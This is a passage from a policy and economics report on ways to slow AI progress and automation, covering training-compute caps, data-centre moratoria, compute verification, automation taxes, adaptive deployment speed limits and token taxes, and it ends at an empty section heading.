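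The argument about foreign competition influenced Trump most. A one-month review takes a month off American developers' lead. If their rivals are several months behind, they would still be ahead after a one-month review but might not be after a six-month one. The restrictions can also send business abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A foreign firm that might lose its software overnight because of its staff's nationality has a good reason to buy a slightly worse model elsewhere.

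## Caps on training compute

A cap on training compute limits the number of operations a developer may use to train one model. It stops developers from building models that need more compute than the limit, whereas a safety review holds back a finished model for weeks or months. No country had such a cap in late 2026. The thresholds already in law, 10^25 FLOP in the EU AI Act and 10^26 in Illinois, give developers of large models extra duties but do not limit training compute.

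Governments can also restrict total computing capacity by controlling chips or the data centres that house them. New York State and hundreds of American towns and counties have paused new data centres, mainly over electricity bills and water.

### Proposed licences and bans

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international control of AI, four of which would ban training runs above a fixed size. The lowest limit is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit. The other three, also from 2025, are *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

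| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Ban above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| *Building the Pause Button* | None given | 10^25 FLOP |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |

The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use about 10^27 FLOP. A cap at that level would hold the largest runs at about their present size. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would limit new runs to a thousandth of that size, and would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

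All four proposals aim to prevent a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to control it. They think that could take decades, and add that a halt would reduce other harms, including mass unemployment. People could keep using existing models, so the agreement would mostly stop the automatable share from rising but wouldn't lower it.

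The United States and China would lead the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the US alone might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They concede that their plan gives up useful AI and the American lead, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### Data-centre moratoria

On July 14, 2026, Governor Hochul ordered New York to stop issuing certain environmental permits for data centres able to draw 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until the state finishes an environmental study. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline (Foley & Lardner, *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting*, 2026). The order does not cover local permits, and it exempts sites used mainly for research, education, medical care or manufacturing (MeriTalk SLG, *New York pauses new hyperscale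 data centers for up to one year*). A stricter bill was on its way to the governor in early December (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*, 2026).

New York was the first state to impose a moratorium on data centres. Maine's legislature had passed one earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it, and 14 state legislatures have considered restrictions, according to Data Center Watch (2026), in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*. Hunter (2026), in *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*, reports more than 300 local moratoria in force across 45 states in early November, most often for one year. On November 3, voters approved 33 of 34 ballot measures to restrict data centres and rejected all 13 that favoured them. President Trump opposes the moratoria but has little direct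 power over them, because data centres rarely need federal permits.

These pauses have probably done little to slow AI so far. Several of the places that adopted one had no data centre planned. Developers can also build elsewhere, or stay just under New York's 50-megawatt threshold, which is enough power for almost 50,000 H100 chips. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Slowing data center construction signals the need for pro-growth reforms* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that developers had cancelled or delayed half their planned construction at the beginning of 2026, partly because of moratoria. But local governments adopted most of the moratoria later, in summer 2026, so grid connection problems are a more likely cause.

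The possible effect is larger in New York, where developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the grid, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*. For comparison, OpenAI's entire computing fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. But the amount of computing power that chipmakers sell worldwide grows 2.5-fold each year. If moratoria permanently removed a tenth of world capacity and none of it moved elsewhere, growth at that rate would make up the loss in about six weeks. A large data centre takes about two years to build, so a pause in 2026 mainly affects the capacity due in 2028.

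### How compute affects the length of tasks AI can do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much AI would be delayed if compute grew more slowly. They measure ability by METR's time horizon, which is the time humans need for software tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew at a steady rate.

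Their theory has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the algorithms and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. A higher β means that new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, and a higher λ means that extra experiments help more. After a while, algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If compute for training and experiments grows at the same rate, then

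growth of Y = k × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where k is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. If k is constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

To test whether k is constant, Whitfill and colleagues looked at Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families that each come in several sizes. Within each family the developers used nearly the same algorithms, so differences in ability mostly reflect compute. One slope fitted both families fairly well, explaining 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. This rose to 95% after correcting for how Llama's developers had divided compute between model size and data. With a k of about 0.45, ten times more training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times longer.

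Two families are a small sample, and ability levelled off somewhat in the largest models. The researchers also inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks.

The slope also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress, about 3.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 2 to 37). Dividing the growth of the time horizon by k gives the growth of effective compute, and subtracting the growth of physical compute leaves the part due to algorithms.

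Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. In the model, this slowdown delays AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and delays 80% reliability on those tasks by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If extra compute also brings diminishing returns, as the levelling off suggests, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

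These dates may already be too late, given the speed-up METR has since found at Anthropic. The theory also treats compute as the only input to better algorithms, so it leaves out AI's help with research.

### Freezing physical compute

In the earlier illustration, the FLOP gap between automating 10% of tasks and automating all of them is 4 orders of magnitude. The time needed to cross it is the gap divided by the base-10 logarithm of annual growth in effective compute. At twelvefold growth, that is 4 / 1.08, or about 3.7 years. If governments froze physical compute at the start and algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year, it would take 4 / 0.54, or about 7.4 years, and the automatable share would grow by 12 percentage points a year instead of 24. If the freeze lasted only one year and growth then returned to twelvefold a year, full automation would come about six months later than without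 the freeze.

These growth rates need checking. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, physical compute grows only 3.4-fold, which is slower than the fivefold annual growth in compute used for frontier training runs. But fivefold growth cannot last indefinitely while the supply of new chips grows only 2.5-fold a year.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts it at 1.6-fold a year when model size and the amount of data stay fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, and attributes much of it to better training data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure.

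| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Years to cross the gap, physical compute growing fivefold | Years to cross the gap, physical compute frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 4.4 | 19.6 |
| 3.5-fold | 3.2 | 7.4 |
| 10-fold | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 60-fold | 1.6 | 2.2 |

A freeze adds 15 years at the lowest rate and about seven months at the highest. The 60-fold figure is probably too high for this purpose, because it measures how fast developers cut the compute needed to match an ability AI already has. They can do that partly by training a small model on a larger one's output, which would not help them surpass the larger model.

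### Would algorithms keep improving?

The calculation assumes that a freeze does not affect algorithmic progress. This contradicts the theory behind the 3.5-fold figure, in which algorithms improve because researchers run ever larger experiments. Under that theory, if experimental compute stopped growing, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would fall towards zero.

An appendix by Whitfill and colleagues adds human researchers to the equation, using estimates for OpenAI, where staff numbers have grown 1.6-fold a year. These estimates imply that if compute stopped growing, algorithms would eventually improve by only 1.35-fold a year. Crossing the gap at that rate would take about 31 years, though the true time would be shorter because progress would slow gradually. Research labour would have to grow about sevenfold a year to keep algorithms improving 3.5-fold a year. No company could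 hire that fast, but AI systems might supply the labour.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) is more doubtful that compute limits would slow research. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models and estimated the compute used in the papers that introduced them. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100 chips. Experiments for the transformer, the design behind most current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, far below the threshold of any proposed ban. These estimates leave out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale, and the count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. The compute used to develop new innovations has also been growing 2.5-fold a year, so a given cap would restrict more research over time.

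*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that much of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress comes from using known algorithms at larger scale, and would stop if compute stopped growing. An earlier study had found that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small models. They attribute most of the rest to the transformer, whose advantage over the older design it replaced grows with the amount of compute. However, their experiments went up to only about 10^18 FLOP, and they extrapolated the results to 10^23.

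The two findings can both be right, because an idea that takes little compute to discover may need a lot of it to be useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that in an extreme case of this, ability stops rising once compute stops growing. It also suggests that researchers may have favoured algorithms that work at large scale because they expected more compute. A freeze would give them a reason to look for other kinds.

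A freeze on all compute would probably cut algorithmic progress well below its current pace, unless AI researchers made up the difference. A cap on the size of each training run would slow progress less, because many experiments would stay under the cap. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

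### Limits on training and limits on running

A training cap limits the range of tasks AI can do, but developers can still run existing models on as many chips as they like, including those the cap frees. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and running models for customers. If final training runs take a tenth of the research compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in one of their calculations, a complete ban on those runs would free 5% of OpenAI's total compute, enough to run about 10% more digital workers. If OpenAI stopped all research as well, it could run twice the original number.

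The larger effect comes from new chips, which would all go to running models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls five- to tenfold a year, and that better algorithms account for about threefold of this. The table combines that threefold gain with 2.5-fold growth in chips:

| Limit | Range of tasks | Digital workers on tasks AI can already do |
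|---|---|---|
| None | Grows at the current pace | 7.5 times as many each year |
| Cap on each training run | Grows more slowly | 7.5 times as many each year, plus a one-off gain from freed chips |
| Cap on total running compute | Grows at the current pace | 3 times as many each year |
| Freeze on all compute | Grows more slowly | Up to 3 times as many each year |

Under a training cap, extra digital workers would add less and less to output because the tasks AI cannot do would limit output. Developers could run each model for longer to widen the range of tasks it can do, but in GATE that is an inefficient substitute for training.

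A cap on running compute would most affect difficult work, which needs far more compute per digital worker. For example, AI could become able to do a surgeon's or an engineer's planning, but hospitals and firms could afford to use it for only a few cases. The cap would also slow training indirectly, because AI companies fund research partly with revenue from customers who run their models.

An economic model should apply a cap on training compute in the automation function and a cap on running compute in the supply of digital workers. A data-centre moratorium tightens both caps, but only for capacity that has not yet been built.

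### Verification and evasion

Enforcing a cap means tracking new chips, finding existing ones and checking what their owners do with them. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need. Existing chips are harder to find. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for.

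Large data centres are easy to spot in satellite images because of their cooling equipment. In one test, a program found every site above 10 megawatts, the power needed for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller sites. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a shipping container and needs only ordinary air conditioning.

How much this matters depends on the cap. Assume that each chip performs 10^15 FLOP a second and spends 40% of its capacity on useful work. A hidden cluster would then need this long to reach each proposed ban:

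| Hidden chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | Centuries |

A government could therefore enforce a cap of 10^27 by watching only large sites, but to enforce a cap of 10^24 it would have to find very small ones. Scher and colleagues would therefore forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Reaching 10^24 with 16 chips would take about five years. Watching only the leading developers would not be enough, because other companies hold most of the world's AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

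Better algorithms also weaken any fixed cap. If they reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability 3.5-fold each year, a government that wants to hold AI at that level must lower the cap at the same rate, to about 1/500 of its original level after five years. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that controls on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could eventually train a dangerous model.

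Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into more capable general AI. They argue that such a ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines such checks but leaves open which research to prohibit. That would be difficult to decide because the same efficiency research can make existing models cheaper to run and new ones more capable.

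Interviews with researchers would also reveal less if AI systems did the research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model can do much of AI development by itself, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. METR's estimate of how much AI already speeds up Anthropic's research suggests that this point may be close. A cap on training alone would then not restrict the use of existing models to do AI research, which would be the main source of further progress.

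## Automation taxes and limits on the speed of deployment

Most of the rules described so far protect patients, passengers or the public from a particular danger, and slower automation is a side effect. Automation taxes and limits on the speed of deployment are meant to control the pace itself. A tax makes each automated task more expensive, so firms automate it later or not at all. A speed limit limits how much more of a technology a firm may deploy in each period. Economists have modeled how fast automation should go, and their answers depend on what a government hopes to gain from the extra time.

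### Time for displaced workers

An insurance clerk whose job AI has taken over may spend a year or two retraining and expect to earn more afterwards. Banks rarely lend against that future income, so the clerk has to cut spending now. When deciding whether to automate, the employer compared the cost with later savings discounted at the market interest rate, which does not reflect how badly the clerk needs money in the first years.

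Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, model a US economy in which displaced workers are slow to change jobs and have limited ability to borrow. They find that firms automate too fast, and that a government would want to slow them down even if it did not care about inequality. Slower automation raises displaced workers' income in the years when they are short of money, but reduces later output. If the government could pay or lend these workers enough to get through those years, this reason for a tax would no longer apply.

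The two economists fitted the model to wages in routine jobs after 1980. Without a tax, automation in the model takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level, compared with 22 years at the best pace. The tax that produces this pace starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25.

Overall welfare rises by only 0.20%. Workers in the automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. Beraja and Zorzi (2022) reported a gain of 4% in the working-paper version, twenty times as much. A change that large between versions suggests that the model is better evidence for the direction of the policy than for the size of its benefit.

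The government could instead top up displaced workers' wages. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that it would have to give the average affected worker about $20,000 to match the benefit of the tax. It would also have to distinguish workers who lost income to automation from those who lost it for other reasons, which is difficult.

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, also recommend a temporary tax, but their reasons include inequality between displaced workers and everyone else. They estimate that the best tax rate on the automation of routine jobs in the US was 7.5% to 10% between 1985 and 1995. In their fastest phase-out scenario, the rate falls to 1% by 2020.

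Their data imply that only 2.7% of workers in routine jobs moved to unaffected work each year. At that rate, it would take about 26 years for half of them to move. In the earlier illustration, AI becomes able to do every task in under four years, and only about a tenth of displaced workers would have moved by then. The case for slowing down therefore looks stronger for AI than for industrial robots. But extra time helps only if there is other work to move to. If AI can soon do the clerk's new job as well, a tax only delays the loss of income.

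Lehr and Restrepo found no gain from slowing technological progress. A small tax on automation stops only the automation that is barely profitable, so the economy gives up little output, and the government can return the revenue to households. Slower progress makes all automation more expensive, including the most valuable, and brings in no revenue. By this reasoning, a cap on training compute is a poor way to protect workers, though it may or may not help prevent a catastrophe.

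*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) presents a model in which the government subsidises AI at first and taxes it later. The model assumes that AI lowers pay for cognitive work relative to manual work. While office workers are better off than manual workers, this narrows the gap between them and makes redistribution easier. Once office workers start to consider manual jobs, more AI widens the gap in the other direction, and a tax becomes the better policy. The model leaves out slow job changes and limits on borrowing, so it gives no reason to delay a tax meant to address them.

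### Tax rates when AI gets cheaper every year

Tax rates of 5% to 10% suit technology whose cost falls slowly. A tax at rate r on the cost of AI delays a firm's switch by log(1 + r) / log(g) years, where g is the factor by which the cost falls each year. If the cost halves every year, a 7% tax delays the switch by about five weeks. A one-year delay would require a 100% tax, and a two-year delay would require a 300% tax.

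A tax set as a share of the replaced worker's pay delays automation for longer, because it does not shrink as AI gets cheaper. The table shows how long each kind of tax would delay automation of a task that AI and a worker currently do at the same cost. The last column uses the 13-fold yearly fall in AI's cost that Epoch AI estimated from benchmarks.

| Tax, paid for as long as AI does the task | Delay if AI costs halve yearly | Delay if they fall 13-fold yearly |
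|---|---|---|
| 7% of the cost of AI | 5 weeks | 10 days |
| 100% of the cost of AI | 1 year | 14 weeks |
| 36% of the worker's pay | 8 months | 9 weeks |
| 90% of the worker's pay | 3.3 years | 11 months |

The tax rates that suited robots would hardly slow AI, even in the halving column, which is probably closer to what firms experience. To give displaced workers a few extra years, a government would have to charge about as much for each automated task as it costs to employ a person to do it.

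American tax law currently favors automation over hiring. An employer pays a payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages and nothing similar on software, so a tax of about that size on AI would mainly offset software's advantage.

### Customers who lose their jobs

Displaced workers also buy less. Most of the spending they cut would have gone to companies other than the one that laid them off, so that company has little reason to consider the loss. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, work out how much extra automation this causes in an industry of identical firms.

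Each of N firms chooses a, the share of its tasks to automate, and pays a tax t on each automated task. Automating a task saves the firm s, before the cost of fitting AI into the business. When AI displaces one worker, the industry loses l in spending, which is the worker's lost income, after any new job or benefits, multiplied by the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products. Tasks get harder to automate as a firm automates more of them, and k measures how quickly this happens, so the last task a firm automates costs an extra k × a.

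A firm keeps automating until the saving on one more task no longer covers the tax, the extra cost and its own share of the lost spending, which is l/N. Setting these equal gives

a = (s − t − l/N) / k

If all the firms decided together to maximise their combined profit, they would count the whole of l and automate (s − l)/k of their tasks. A tax of

t = l × (1 − 1/N)

makes each firm choose that share by itself, because it charges the firm for the spending its rivals lose.

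Let a worker's pay be 1, and let s = 0.6, l = 0.4 and k = 1. With ten firms and no tax, each firm automates 0.6 − 0.04 = 0.56 of its tasks. The firms as a group would do best if each automated 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 of its tasks, and a tax of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 would bring them to that share. That tax is 36% of a worker's pay and 90% of the cost of the AI, far above the rates in the models of displaced workers.

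| Firms in the industry | Automated share without a tax | Best share for the firms together | Tax per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.596 | 0.20 | 0.396 |

A monopoly needs no tax because it bears the whole loss of spending that its layoffs cause. With ten firms, an automation level of 0.56 lowers each firm's profit by 4.5% of its original wage bill compared with no automation, whereas a level of 0.20 would raise it by 2%. No firm can gain by holding back alone, since it would still lose sales because of the others' layoffs and would give up its own savings from automation. For the same reason, an agreement among firms to automate less would fail unless someone could enforce it.

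A tax on profits doesn't change how much a firm chooses to automate, because it takes the same fraction of profit whatever the firm does. A basic income paid equally to everyone supports spending, but it doesn't change the firm's choice either, because each additional layoff still costs the industry just as much. Retraining helps because people who find new jobs keep spending. If it halved l to 0.2, the best automated share would rise to 0.40 and the automation tax would fall to 0.18. If displaced workers ended up earning more than before, l would be negative, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation.

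### How far to trust the demand argument

The figure of 0.20 depends on Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measuring gains as the sum of profits and wages in money, which leaves out the benefit customers get from lower prices. In the basic version of their model, AI produces exactly as much per task as a person did, so the industry's output never changes and lower spending only lowers prices. Firms lose revenue, but customers who still have an income get the same goods for less.

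In an extension of their model, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let AI produce more per task than a person. Firms then also automate to take sales from one another, and the tax their formula sets is too low to restrain them. They acknowledge that their measure understates what consumers gain from the extra output. A planner who counted the full gain would allow more automation than the formula does.

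The model also covers only one industry in one period. In the basic version, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, and letting them do so shrinks the problem without removing it. The model has no central bank to cut interest rates when spending falls, and it allows no time for new kinds of work to appear. But the economists point out that a single-industry model also misses some of the harm, because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others.

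If Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are right, profits should fall during mass layoffs, most of all in industries with many competing firms. Cheaper technology normally raises profits, so this pattern would be hard to explain otherwise. They acknowledge that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to produce it. The job cuts that Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026 were roughly one in a thousand US jobs. The argument describes a danger of a faster transition and doesn't justify a tax of 36% of pay today.

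### Waiting to learn about harm

A government may also want time to find out whether a technology is dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy whose sectors can switch one by one to a technology that grows faster than the old one but might turn out to be harmful. If it does, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. The best plan in the model therefore starts with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and speeds up later.

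In the paper's numerical example, the estimated chance that the technology is harmful starts at 20%, and if it is harmful, a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. If none has appeared, the estimate falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Half the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot go back to the old one, and the damage is between one and five times what a sector produces. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

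In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, better technology should be adopted more slowly because they assume that more capable systems do more damage when they go wrong. Also, if the technology will grow for a long time, delaying it by a few years gives up little of its total value. The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and they depend heavily on the assumed 20-year wait for a disaster. If a disaster took two years to appear on average, the estimated chance of harm would fall to 3% after four years instead of 40 years.

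A tax could make firms account for the part of the harm they ignore, but the rate would have to differ between sectors. A single rate cannot change the order in which sectors adopt a technology, and the sectors that gain most from it may be those where it does the most damage to others. Acemoglu and Lensman show that if regulators cannot set a separate rate for each sector, banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date is better than doing nothing.

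### Harms that only use reveals

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed regardless of how much it uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that harm shows up only through use, and sooner with wider use. Both kinds of learning occur with AI. OpenAI discovered before release that GPT-6 Astra could attack browsers, but only a real power cut revealed that Waymo's cars would block San Francisco's streets when the traffic lights failed.

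Gans's model has two periods. Using AI brings a benefit b in each period and, if it turns out to be harmful, a damage d that is larger than b. The chance that it is harmful is m, and D is the weight given to the second period. If society can stop using AI after discovering harm, trying it everywhere at once is worthwhile as long as

b − m × d + D × (1 − m) × b > 0

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period, and the last is the benefit of continuing if no harm appears. With b = 1, d = 4 and D = 0.9, full adoption is worthwhile up to a 39% chance of harm. Without the chance to learn, the limit would be 25%, so learning by use justifies adoption in some cases where society expects a loss in the first period.

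The answer changes if society cannot reverse adoption, because whatever it adopts in the first period goes on doing damage in the second:

| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first step if society can reverse it | Best first step if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Adopt fully | Adopt fully |
| 20% | Adopt fully | Adopt about 69% |
| 25% | Adopt fully | Adopt half |
| 35% | Adopt fully | Do not adopt |
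| 45% | Do not adopt | Do not adopt |

These figures come from the payoffs in Gans's 2024 draft, because two of the formulas printed there do not follow from them.

The right speed of deployment depends on how people would discover the harm and whether they could undo it. A regulator can order a tax office to stop using a program that miscalculates refunds, so a wide trial may be the quickest way to find its faults. Nobody can recall a model whose weights are public, so testing before release is much more valuable.

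### A speed limit that adapts

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from use with learning from the passage of time. In its model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and both the firm and the regulator learn in these two ways. The firm may know more than the regulator, and the regulator doesn't know how much more, or exactly how much risk the firm is willing to take.

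They recommend that in each period the regulator work out how far it would scale up the technology if it were in charge, given what it knows so far, and make that level the legal maximum. The firm may go more slowly, and the regulator revises later limits as evidence comes in.

A city might, for example, allow 1,000 robotaxis in the first year and 3,000 in the second if the safety record is good, or stay at 1,000 if it isn't. If the company learns from its own data that the cars misjudge cyclists and decides to stop at 600, that must be good for the public too, because the company gains more from expansion than the public does, or bears less of the harm. If the company has no such private information and expands to the limit, the city gets the fleet it would have chosen.

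The city therefore never does worse than if it had run the fleet itself. No other rule can guarantee more, because the company may know nothing that the city doesn't. A tax on expansion below the limit gives a weaker guarantee, since it could hold back a company that has no reason to stop. Paying companies to keep up with the limit can give an equally strong guarantee, but it would encourage a company with bad news to keep expanding. The city would later want to cancel the payments, so companies could not rely on them. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the number of possible deployment levels is finite, the adaptive limit is the only rule that gives the best possible guarantee and that the regulator would never want to abandon.

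The result holds only under three conditions. The firm must know at least as much as the regulator, be more willing than the public to take risks, and be unable to scale the technology back down. The second condition fails when a firm is more cautious than the public would like. A hospital that fears lawsuits may use less AI than would be best for patients, and an upper limit will not make it use more. The third condition is too strict for many uses, because they can be scaled back. California, for example, took Waymo's cars off its freeways.

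The guarantee also concerns the worst case, so a regulator with good information about the firm might do better on average with a tax. The theorem does not determine the limit, which depends on the regulator's own estimate of benefits and harms. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from scaling them up. A correct speed limit might therefore have been too high to restrict anyone in 2023.

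California's staged vehicle permits come close to an adaptive limit on deployment speed, because a company has to build a record before it can expand. The fleet cap proposed in Washington, DC, would have been hard to adjust, because raising it would have required a new law.

In an economic model, a speed limit is a maximum yearly rise in the permitted share. In the earlier illustration, the automatable share climbs from 10% to 100% in 3.75 years. If the permitted share could legally rise by only 10 percentage points a year, it would be 47.5% by then and would reach 100% after nine years. The gap between the two shares would grow until the automatable share reached 100%, whereas a fixed review lag would keep the gap constant.

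### Taxes that exist and taxes on the table

Governments have taxed few automated tasks directly. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) describe the main American proposals as of July 2026, and Beraja and Zorzi list older measures from Nevada, South Korea and Geneva.

| Measure | Status | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders's AI wealth fund bill | Introduced | Stock of large AI companies, taxed once |
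| Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Proposed | Contributions from technology companies |
| Senator Elizabeth Warren's AI tax | Proposed | AI companies, with attention to data-centre energy |
| Virginia's data-centre tax | Approved by legislators | Electricity use |
| Nevada's vehicle tax | Imposed | Autonomous vehicles |
| South Korea's "robot tax" | Adopted | Smaller tax credits for investment in automation |
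| Geneva's checkout tax | Proposed | Automated cashiers |

Most of these taxes would raise money without changing the pace much. A company that owes a one-time tax on its stock has the same reasons to automate the next task as before. A tax on electricity would raise the cost of running AI only slightly. An H100 chip with its cooling draws about a kilowatt, or roughly $700 of electricity a year at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The $30,000 chip loses about $9,000 of its value a year at GATE's 30% depreciation rate. A 10% electricity tax would raise the combined yearly cost by about 0.7%.

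Raising revenue may be reason enough to tax automation. Faivre and Cen note that payroll taxes bring in less as software replaces employees, and that a new tax could pay for retraining or for inspectors to enforce other AI laws. In the US, tax bills are also easier to pass than most regulation, because Congress can pass them with a simple majority.

The most detailed proposal is for a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write and that AI companies bill for. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, suggest adding a percentage to the bill. At a rate of 10%, a customer who bought $1 of tokens would pay another 10 cents in tax. The tax would go to the country where the customer is, even if the data centre was elsewhere.

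Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers and exempt sales between businesses. Someone who paid for a chatbot at home would owe the tax, but an insurer that used the same model to replace 500 clerks would not. The exemption follows the standard advice that taxes shouldn't distort how firms produce things, but it removes most of the effect on automation, so the tax is better understood as a source of revenue.

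They also argue that a token tax tracks the work AI displaces better than a tax on computing operations (FLOP) would. If a developer halves the computation needed to build a website, a FLOP tax falls by half, while the number of tokens stays the same. But their tax is a percentage of the price, so it would also fall if the developer passed the saving on to customers. Only a fixed charge per token would avoid this, but tokens are an inconsistent unit because models split the same sentence differently and some languages need more tokens than others.

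### Counting automated work

To tax automated tasks, a government has to count them. If a lawyer used to write a contract in four hours and now corrects an AI draft in one, a tax office could count that as three-quarters of an automated task or as no automation. A new firm that has never employed a bookkeeper has no earlier workforce to compare with. Dismissal costs avoid this problem because an employer can count the people it dismisses, but they miss the new firm because it has no bookkeepers to dismiss.

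Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that tax authorities could estimate automation closely enough to tax it by combining payroll records, software purchases and compulsory reports. In their model, an approximate tax would still help, because the loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual and best levels of automation. In the ten-firm example, a tax of 0.18, half the right amount, would remove three-quarters of the loss. But compulsory reports may be less useful than Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas hope. New York's layoff notices already include a question about AI, and no employer cited it in the first year, even though there was no tax to avoid.

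Tokens are easier to count than tasks, but a company taxed on them has a reason to underreport. Irwin and colleagues propose three checks. First, the cloud company that runs the model compares the reported count with its own records. If that fails, the government charges a standard amount based on average use of that kind of model. As a last resort, auditors inspect the model itself. The first two checks need methods that researchers haven't developed yet, so for now every serious check would require access to the developer's secrets.

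A firm can also download an open model and run it on its own chips, so there is no bill to tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to close this loophole. This would require tracking ordinary companies' chips as well as developers', which is a much larger task than enforcing a cap of 10^27 FLOP on training.

### Lost output and work that moves abroad

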